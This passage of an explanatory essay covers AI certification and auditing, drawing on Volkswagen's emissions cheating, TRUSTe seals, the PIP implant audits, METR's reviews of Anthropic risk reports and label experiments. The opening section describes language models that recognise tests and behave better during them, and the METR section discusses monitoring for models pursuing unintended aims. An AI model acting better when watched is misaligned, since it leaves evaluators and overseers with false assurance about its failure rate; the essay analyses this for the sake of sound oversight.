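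Some language models also recognise that they are being tested, and say so in their written reasoning. If a model behaves better when this happens, the test will understate its failure rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. It then fails only 0.5% of test cases and has a 22% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure, compared with about one in five million if it couldn't recognise tests. If it does get through, the tester would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, when it is really 5%.

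In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions certification for its diesel cars, using software that detected a laboratory test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference. Drawing test cases from real use and continuing to check after release can likewise help expose such behaviour in language models. But Volkswagen's engineers had written their software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code responsible. In a language model, the behaviour may have emerged from training without anyone intending it, so there would be no line of code to find.

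### Is good performance enough?

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They argue that performance alone leaves assessors unsure how far the results extend beyond the tests, how the system fails, what biases it has and who is liable. They want assessors to also check whether a model's reasons agree with known physics, much as an engineer inspects a structure as well as load-testing it. They acknowledge that some explanations create a false sense of understanding, so assessors would have to test the explanations too.

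Doctors could rely on aspirin because trials measured its effects, and the same argument applies to many medical AI systems. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable, a few hundred suitable cases can show that a system meets it, and an assessor may not need to know much about how the system works. No trial could come close to showing that a system meets a one-in-a-billion target. Aviation has never certified its most critical software on performance alone, and relies on people being able to read the software and explain why each part is there.

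Understanding how a system works also helps most when conditions change. Suppose two landing systems have each passed 300 tests, but one relies on runway edges and the other on haze. An assessor couldn't distinguish them by their test results, but one who had looked inside would expect the second to fail on a clear day. The assessor still couldn't tell from this how often the first would mistake a road for a runway.

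The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. That position is reasonable for software that can push an aircraft's nose down. It is harder to defend for a network that suggests an altitude, because the pilot can ignore the suggestion and a few thousand hours of flight would show how often it is wrong.

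## When does a certificate deserve to be believed?

Most people who rely on a certified product never see the tests behind the certificate. The hospital's buyer may read them, but Mrs Jones won't, and even the buyer has to trust that somebody ran them honestly. In practice, people judge the certificate by the institution that issued it.

The standard behind a certificate has to measure what matters to the people who rely on it. The assessor has to be competent, independent of the maker and able to see the evidence. The certificate has to state which product it covers, for what use and under what conditions. Somebody must have the power to withdraw it, and the assessor should lose something if it is wrong. If even one of these conditions is missing, the certificate can be worthless. The FAA had the expertise and the power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate, but Boeing did not give it the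 most worrying test result.

### The privacy seal that marked worse websites

From the late 1990s, a company called TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show visitors that they handled personal data properly. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer, using SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The company's software gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

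| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should have become more suspicious of the site. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. By the rule for weighing an expert's approval, a visitor who saw the seal should have more than halved their estimate of the odds that the site was safe. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

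Economists call this adverse selection: the people keenest to take up an offer are the ones it suits least. How much a seal tells visitors depends on who applies as well as on who passes:

P(seal | bad site) / P(seal | good site) = (application rate of bad sites / application rate of good sites) × (pass rate of bad applicants / pass rate of good applicants)

Suppose bad sites apply three times as often as good ones, perhaps because a famous company gains less from a seal than a doubtful one. A certifier that passes 95% of good applicants must then pass fewer than 32% of bad ones for its seal to be evidence that a site is good. TRUSTe's seal was misleading, and it would have had to reject 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it certified just to make the seal uninformative.

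TRUSTe had little reason to be strict. It charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from a site it refused. It relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of what they did, and several of its rules repeated what the law or the credit-card networks already required. Edelman found a report of only two revoked seals in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

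Why did anybody still value the seal? TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from the reputation they had given it. In archived membership lists, the share of untrustworthy sites rose from none of 61 in July 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (Edelman had to assume that sites had behaved in the past as they did at the time of the study.)

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said it turned away 12% of applicants and required changes from every site it accepted, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad members Edelman had named was listed by mistake and that two others had left.

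TRUSTe was right that Edelman had measured something the seal did not cover. The seal concerned whether a site disclosed its privacy practices, kept to them and offered people choices, and it set no limit on how much email a site could send. One member's privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses, and an address given to that site received 485 messages a week. The site may have followed all of TRUSTe's rules, but visitors tended to read the seal as a general sign of a decent business, so the standard did not test what they cared about.

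TRUSTe did not always apply even its own standard. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Visitors misled by a seal had little hope of compensation, since TRUSTe told them in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, had a better record. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and to have handled complaints satisfactorily. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from a random selection, though a difference that small could be luck. Its strictness also had drawbacks. It had issued just 631 certificates, applicants faced long delays, and the bureau later closed the programme to new members.

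### The implants with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP hired a German one, TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004.

By then PIP was already filling many implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. French inspectors found out in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

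TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP repeatedly but always announced its visits. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), PIP switched production back to the approved gel before each visit and hid every trace of the other gel.

PIP failed to hide one trace, which anybody who could read an order book might have found. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its records without inventing purchases of approved gel. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, accepted that this was an obvious anomaly. The auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. They should then have come back unannounced, and simply asking the gel's supplier would have confirmed the problem.

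In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts had found it was itself a victim of the fraud. In court, it added that matching gel to implants was complicated because an auditor would have to pick one material out of many and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also argued that reported ruptures had stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, much the same as for other makers. If so, injury reports would not have revealed the fraud for years.

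The company also had some support from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. That court held that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine products or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might break the rules. This is an awkward combination, because an assessor who need not look will seldom find the evidence that obliges it to look harder. (EU rules adopted in 2017 now require unannounced audits.)

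PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women, and some of their insurers, tried to recover their losses from the certifier. The European court left that question to national law, and the answers differed:

- In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled out claims based on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get its implants onto the market. It allowed claims based on the medical-device law, which exists to protect patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.
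- In France, the Cour d'appel d’Aix-en-Provence, in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in all. It rejected another 6,205 claimants whose papers didn't show that they had the certified model.
- In 2023, reviewing one of that court's judgments, the Cour de cassation let the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties stand but quashed most of the rest. The lower court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

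The French case then went to another court, in Lyon. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two further French rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections that could have revealed the defect. Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when a decision takes more than thirteen years.

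### What does an AI certificate cover?

PIP's case matters for AI because one of the main AI certificates also concerns an organisation's procedures. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks, for instance, whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps the required records. A supplier with this certificate is probably more likely to notice a problem with its hospital alert and to know who should fix it.

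But the certificate doesn't show that the alert's flags are right. Two suppliers could both hold one even if the first's alert catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and the second's catches 50%. A buyer still needs test results to know how accurate each alert is.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues compared ten ways of governing AI, including laws, standards and labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for measuring real-world impact and for giving buyers a signal they can use.

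Product schemes assess a particular system or service. Examples are TRUSTIFAI in Austria, the CertifAIEd programme of the engineering body IEEE, and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark aimed at consumers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated the last two strong on both measurement and assurance, and found that only the Swiss label gives the public a recognised mark. None of the ten schemes requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

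A product certificate can also be vague, and a hospital can do very little with one that reads "certified trustworthy AI". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that before an auditor can judge whether a system copes with changed conditions, the claim has to name the system, the behaviour that counts as acceptable and the conditions. For the alert, the claim might be: "Version 4 flags at least 80% of adult ward patients who deteriorate within 24 hours, even when a tenth of laboratory values are missing." A hospital can check whether that covers its own wards.

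An auditor's access also limits what an audit can find. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only try inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access can include training data, internal test results and other records of how the company built the system.

The evidence against PIP was of the third kind. Testing implants that PIP had chosen would have proved nothing, because PIP could have handed over good ones. With the same kind of access, an auditor of the hospital alert could find that some test patients were also in the training data, or that the maker had tried twenty versions and reported only the best. An auditor with complete access to the finished model, but nothing else, could miss both problems.

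Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for such audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list catch more problems. The list covers reassessment after the model, its data or its surroundings change. Because an AI system can change in these ways, its certificate should name a version and have an end date.

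### What can an outside reviewer find out?

Some AI companies let outsiders examine their safety arguments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports.

Anthropic redacts sensitive material from the public versions of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without the redactions. METR (2026) again received an unredacted version when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing the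 companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

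This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company's monitors caught 18 of the 20 incidents it publishes and 10 of the 20 it withholds as too sensitive. Readers would see a 90% success rate, but the reviewer would see 70% across all 40 incidents.

METR's best guess was still that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Risk that is low because the model is weak probably won't stay low when a better model arrives, whereas risk that is low because the safeguards work may. If a certificate stated only "low risk", readers couldn't tell which case applied.

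METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement should provide only limited reassurance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer would agree in 90% of cases where the risk is low and in 60% where it is high. Somebody who started at even odds should be only 60% confident that the risk is low after learning that the reviewer agreed.

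A review like this is not certification, because METR can publish its disagreement but has no legal power to stop a release, and it depends on the company for access. The review does show what an assessor with good access and nothing to gain from a pass can add. In this case, it gave a better account of why the risk was low and how weak the evidence was.

### Who will do the auditing?

The market for AI assurance is growing, but independent assessors are a small part of it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), counted 524 companies, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. It also said that outside assessors face obstacles, including uncertainty about the quality of their services, a shortage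 of skills and limited access to information about the systems they assess. Largely the same problems of competence and access make a certificate hard to believe.

The United States has many proposals for outside assessment of AI but little agreement on what it should be. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and ideas from industry. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes the main kinds. Some proposals would require audits only for certain uses of AI. Others would set up a single testing body, a government agency that approves systems before release, or a field of private "independent verification organisations" that certify models against particular claims. Another would place outside assessors inside the companies.

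The Center warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition favours third-party audits and advised lawmakers on some of the laws.

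| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results |
| California | Starts work on standards for auditors, and bans anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits |
| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 |

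Illinois has dealt with access and California with competence. The Coalition expects auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations, as in accounting, where Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

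The deadlines are in an odd order, because the companies have to hire their auditors in December but the standards for their internal controls are due only in January. Until then, each company and the auditor it pays will have to decide between themselves what to check. The arrangement could still become useful if the standards are specific and the auditors can publish what they find.

### The case for independent certification

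Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that without certification, careful AI companies gain too little from their care. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so honest sellers lose out. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on safety describes its product in much the same words as one that doesn't. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% expected companies that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% thought they were good at assessing the risks.

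They think publishing more information would not solve this, because it can put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that lists its system's weaknesses also reveals them to competitors, regulators and people who might sue, which it could avoid by staying quiet. A trusted assessor could examine the details and publish a result that buyers can compare.

One proposed certification scheme has several tiers. The lowest would rest on evidence that responsible companies already collect, and the higher ones would require increasing evidence that the system benefits people in real use. The assessor would have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The scheme's model for getting companies to join is SOC 2, an audit of how service companies protect customer data. No law required the audit, but suppliers had to adopt it once large customers began to insist on it.

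Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that nobody can yet measure what such a scheme would certify. They reply that leading developers already have test results, incident records and monitoring logs, which an outsider could standardise and verify. Anthropic wrote a long report from this kind of evidence, but METR's October review still found it inadequate, which is a reason to doubt the reply. The reply is more convincing for a hospital alert, because an assessor can count patient outcomes.

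Another objection is that regulation is the proper tool, because laws have democratic authority and the power to compel. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that the law should set minimum standards, but say that it moves slowly and that certification can help in the meantime. Their position is reasonable as long as a voluntary scheme doesn't become an excuse to delay legislation. Edelman notes that the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening.

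The third objection is that buyers may care more about price and convenience than certification. The proposed answer is to build certificates into purchasing rules, insurance and investors' due diligence. This would make a certificate valuable, but it would also attract companies that want one without doing the work. Hospitals and other large buyers can protect themselves by asking for the test results and dropping a supplier that fails. A member of the public who sees a badge on a chatbot has little way to check it, much like a visitor to a site with a TRUSTe seal.

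Papakonstantinou and colleagues know that the industry could capture its certifiers, and they want public-interest governance and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. However, none of their five design requirements makes a certifier liable for a careless certificate. Edelman proposed such liability for privacy seals, at least for the worst mistakes, and the courts in the PIP cases also moved toward it. An AI certifier that had to compensate patients for its own negligence would have a good reason to carry out unannounced inspections.

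## Do people trust certified AI systems by the right amount?

An accurate certificate can still do harm if people misread it. A nurse who thinks a certified alert misses nobody may stop checking unflagged patients, while one who ignores the certificate may keep dismissing a good alert. Researchers have run several experiments on certificates, seals and labels for AI, but most test only whether a label raises trust.

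### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, read about the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same systems again as if they had the label.

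Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. But people who rate the same thing twice, with a label introduced in between, can easily guess what the researchers expect. (The foundation behind the label also gave some money towards recruiting the sample.)

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by showing different versions to different people. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. A simple "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in the system's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use it by slightly more.

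The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Trust in the system's competence was 2.1 points higher with the simple label than with none, and 2.6 points higher with the detailed one. The detailed label increased trust even though it only named the requirements and gave no test results.

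In the third experiment, whose 846 participants roughly represented the British population, the detailed label raised trust in competence by only 0.8 points. This smaller figure is probably the better guide, because the first two experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages.

Everyone in the third experiment also rated a second system, described as uncertified. People who had seen a labelled system rated the second one 3.9 for competence, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. Whether this fall is reasonable depends on how common labels are. Suppose half of all systems are good. If 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones have a label, an unlabelled system has only a 20% chance of being good. If the scheme is new, and only 4% of good systems and 1% of bad ones have a label, the chance is 49%, so a missing label should barely reduce trust. De Almeida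 and colleagues told participants only that some systems had labels, so nobody could work out how far trust ought to fall.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Twelve had a traffic-light label showing green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate or red for low, and four had no label. Trust and willingness to use the product rose with the trustworthiness level shown, and people said they would pay more for a higher level. They rated the unlabelled products about the same as the yellow ones.

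Participants knew what the colours meant, and Pfeuffer had assigned the colours to products at random. The results therefore show that people understood and believed the label, but can't show whether anyone trusted a product by the right amount, because the products did not exist.

The labels had more effect on people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, who trusted green products more than others did and red products less. Pfeuffer treats this result cautiously, partly because some ratings may already have been near the bottom of the scale. If the result holds up, labels may have less effect on people who know little about AI, the group certification is meant to help.

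### Labels that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. For 392 of them, the adviser was a program called FinBot. Some were told nothing about its quality, some read that the inspection company TÜV had certified it, and some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would work correctly. The other 128 people had a certified human adviser.

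| Adviser | People | Average trust (1–5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust and money between the three versions of FinBot could easily be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of a real effect in the verified version's higher median. But its average was only about €4,300 higher than for the version with no information, and people favoured round sums, which makes the median unstable.

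People rated their understanding of the verified FinBot at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the version with no information. Yet they had learned only that somebody had proved something about it, not how it chose investments. A certificate may therefore make people feel that they understand a system better without telling them much about how it works.

The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Participants rated the adviser's dependability at an average of 4.9 out of 7 after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, although they had read that the market was partly responsible.

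One result of this kind is weak evidence. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 80% of five-year periods and a poor one in 70%. Someone who was 50% confident that an adviser was good should become 53% confident after a gain, or 40% confident after a loss. However, the proof didn't predict profits either, because it was meant to ensure that FinBot respected each client's goals and attitude to risk.

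### Why the results differ

The wording of the labels probably explains much of the difference in results. De Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and asked whether they trusted it. Participants who saw the certified FinBot read that it met the necessary standards and followed proper processes, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly, so they may have been right not to invest more.

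Familiarity also affects trust in a label, but it can't be the whole explanation. TÜV is well known in Germany for inspecting cars, yet its certificate had no clear effect on trust, while an invented label raised it. Respect for the issuer may matter more. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification most, even though they understood seals for formal verification least.

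Scharowski and colleagues report that the label had a bigger effect when the stakes were high, but people trusted the high-stakes systems less to begin with, which left more room for improvement. The label closed 18% of the gap to a perfect score of 100 for high-stakes systems and 20% for low-stakes ones. Hiring may be an exception, because willingness to use AI for it rose from 36 to 64. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label worked about equally well for job applications and music recommendations. Trust in the competence of the unlabelled systems differed by only about a third of a point between high and low stakes, so the result fits the idea that starting trust matters more than the stakes.

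All these participants were also responding to imagined situations, with no real job or inheritance at stake. What people say about trust is only a rough guide to what they do. Even in the robo-adviser study, where the money was imaginary, trust ratings explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much participants invested.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The experiment tested warnings rather than certificates, but it gives good reason to doubt that a change in trust ratings always means a change in behaviour.

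### A single badge or several grades?

Most certification labels are binary, so a product either has one or doesn't. Scharowski and colleagues point out that people can't tell from a missing label that a product is untrustworthy, because it may have failed the audit or never been audited. Pfeuffer therefore argues for compulsory labels with several levels.

Labelling has to be compulsory, because if buyers treat an unlabelled product like a yellow one, a company that expects a red label does better by leaving it off. Under a voluntary scheme, shops would soon contain green products, some yellow ones and many with no label.

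Grades also make it harder to know what a label means. Pfeuffer combined seven criteria, including privacy and fairness, into a traffic light but gave no formula, because in Pfeuffer's view nobody has yet agreed on objective standards for the levels. If a certifier averaged seven scores, each out of ten, a hospital alert that scored 9 on six criteria and 3 on accuracy would average 8.1 and might well get a green light.

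In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues heard similar concerns from 16 people, most of whom had built AI models. The interviewees compared two labels for image-recognition models, designed like the energy labels on washing machines. The labels gave an overall grade and coloured ratings for accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness (here, how well the model performs on deliberately altered images).

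Many participants liked comparing models at a glance. But one took high robustness to mean that a model rarely made things up, and another asked what green meant for them. Several could not tell how the separate ratings produced the overall grade. They suggested adding a second page of explanations or letting users set how much each rating counts. The labels also drew attention to what they included. People talked more about energy use after seeing it on a label than when describing their needs beforehand. If a label covers only privacy and security, a hospital buyer might forget to ask how many patients an alert misses.

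The choice between a single colour and separate grades therefore depends on the reader. One colour may be enough for a shopper choosing a smart fridge, but a hospital needs a grade for each quality and the figures behind it, because better privacy doesn't make up for missed patients.

### Trusting more is not the same as trusting better

Suppose a label raises the share of a system's advice that people accept from 60% to 80%. If the system is right 95% of the time, people accept 19 more correct answers and one more wrong one for every hundred pieces of advice. If the system is right only 60% of the time, they accept 12 more correct answers and eight more wrong ones. A study that measured only trust could report the same success in both cases.

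In 12 interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held before their survey, participants noted that the label gave no accuracy figures, and some thought it could lead to "blind trust". The label's "reliability" section includes keeping a service available, but an alert could run without interruption for years and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. Only two of the 12 participants thought that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected.

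*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes an online experiment that comes closer to testing whether people trust certified AI systems by the right amount. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects weakened after they had used the system. This is more encouraging for tools whose mistakes soon become obvious than for systems such as a lender's, where many mistakes stay hidden.

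Experience can also change what people think of the label itself. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that trust was fragile when the labels were wrong, and called for research on repeated exposure. People could similarly lose trust in a hospital alert's certificate after one well-publicised case of a missed patient, even if the alert was performing exactly as certified.

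### A study with right answers

To test whether people trust a certified system by the right amount, researchers need a task in which the right amount is known. They could ask nurses to use two alerts on a simulated ward where 10% of patients deteriorate. Both alerts wrongly flag 10% of stable patients, but alert A catches 80% of those who deteriorate and alert B only 50%. As before, a bedside check is worthwhile when the risk of deterioration is above 3%, and a move to intensive care when it is above 40%.

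| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for a flagged patient | 47% | 36% |
| Right response to a flag | Move to intensive care | Check, but don't move |
| Risk for an unflagged patient | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Right response to no flag | No extra check | Check |

The screen would show only the patient's age and whether the alert had flagged them, so that these answers are correct for adults. Nurses would earn a bonus for good decisions. A missed patient would cost them about 32 times as much as a needless check, to match the 3% threshold.

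The researchers would randomly assign each nurse to one of four groups. The first would see no label, the second the same badge on both alerts, and the third a green label on A and a yellow one on B. The fourth would see the risks from the table and a warning that nobody had tested either alert on patients under 18. The second and third groups would have to click once to see that warning.

Some of the patients would be teenagers, for whom neither alert works better than chance. Their risk is 10% whether or not an alert flags them, so all of them need a check, and none should be moved to intensive care just because an alert flagged them. A nurse who uses alert A and skips the unflagged teenagers is relying on the certificate for something it doesn't cover.

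Suppose nurses who see the plain badge check half of the unflagged teenagers, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in the fourth group. With ten of these teenagers per nurse, and a correlation of 0.2 between one nurse's decisions, they would need about 110 nurses in each group, or 440 in all. That is fewer people than Tausch and colleagues recruited, though nurses are harder to find than online volunteers.

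Halfway through the study, the researchers could start telling the nurses what had happened to each patient. Good decisions from the start would suggest that the nurses had understood the label. If their decisions improved only after this feedback, they would have learned from the patients' outcomes instead, and on a real ward some patients would already have come to harm by then.

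## When does the law require understanding, and when does it accept certification?

Legislators also have to decide whether to rely on the user of an AI system, on an outside assessor, or on both. American law on medical software makes this choice openly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and the maker often needs its permission before selling a new one. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet four conditions:

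- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

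The condition about independent review lets a doctor's understanding take the place of a regulator's assessment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets all four conditions. This guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it may have to defend its reading of the law.

### What a doctor must be able to check

The FDA recommends that the company tell users, in plain language:

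- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which information about the patient it uses, and how staff should obtain it;
- how the developers built it, for example from clinical trials, an expert panel or machine learning;
- what data they relied on, so that a doctor can judge whether those patients resemble their own;
- how well it did in clinical studies, and for which groups its performance is untested or varies a lot.

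For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected, such as a blood test that nobody took. Doctors don't have to see the code, and the method can stay secret if they get enough background in plain language.

The FDA also worries about overloading people with information. It wants the information most relevant to a decision to come first, with more detail available as appropriate. This is a layered explanation, although the FDA doesn't use that term.

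One of the FDA's examples fails this test despite a good deal of documentation. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Doctors know what it is for and have plenty of time to think. But they can't see which facts it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also don't know how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, so a doctor with an unusual patient can't tell whether the training data included similar patients.

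### Why some software stays regulated

The FDA does not accept independent review as a safeguard for urgent decisions, because a health professional is unlikely to have time for it. The agency also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. If checking the basis of a flag took a nurse 15 minutes, the 1,140 flags in the earlier hospital example would take 285 hours.

The FDA applies this quite strictly. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it. The software could be equally accurate and well explained in both cases, but the doctor has less time to think in the second.

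Software that analyses medical images stays regulated however good its explanations are. That can't be only because doctors are unable to check its output. If a program outlines a suspected fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the same spot and form an opinion in seconds, which most doctors can't do with a risk score. The FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years. A practical reason to continue is that radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the images themselves.

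Tools for patients and their carers stay regulated too, because Congress exempted only software that advises health professionals. An insulin calculator for a diabetic patient is a device even if it shows every step of the calculation. This makes sense if the exemption depends on professional judgement. However, the FDA does not enforce all of its device rules against low-risk software for patients.

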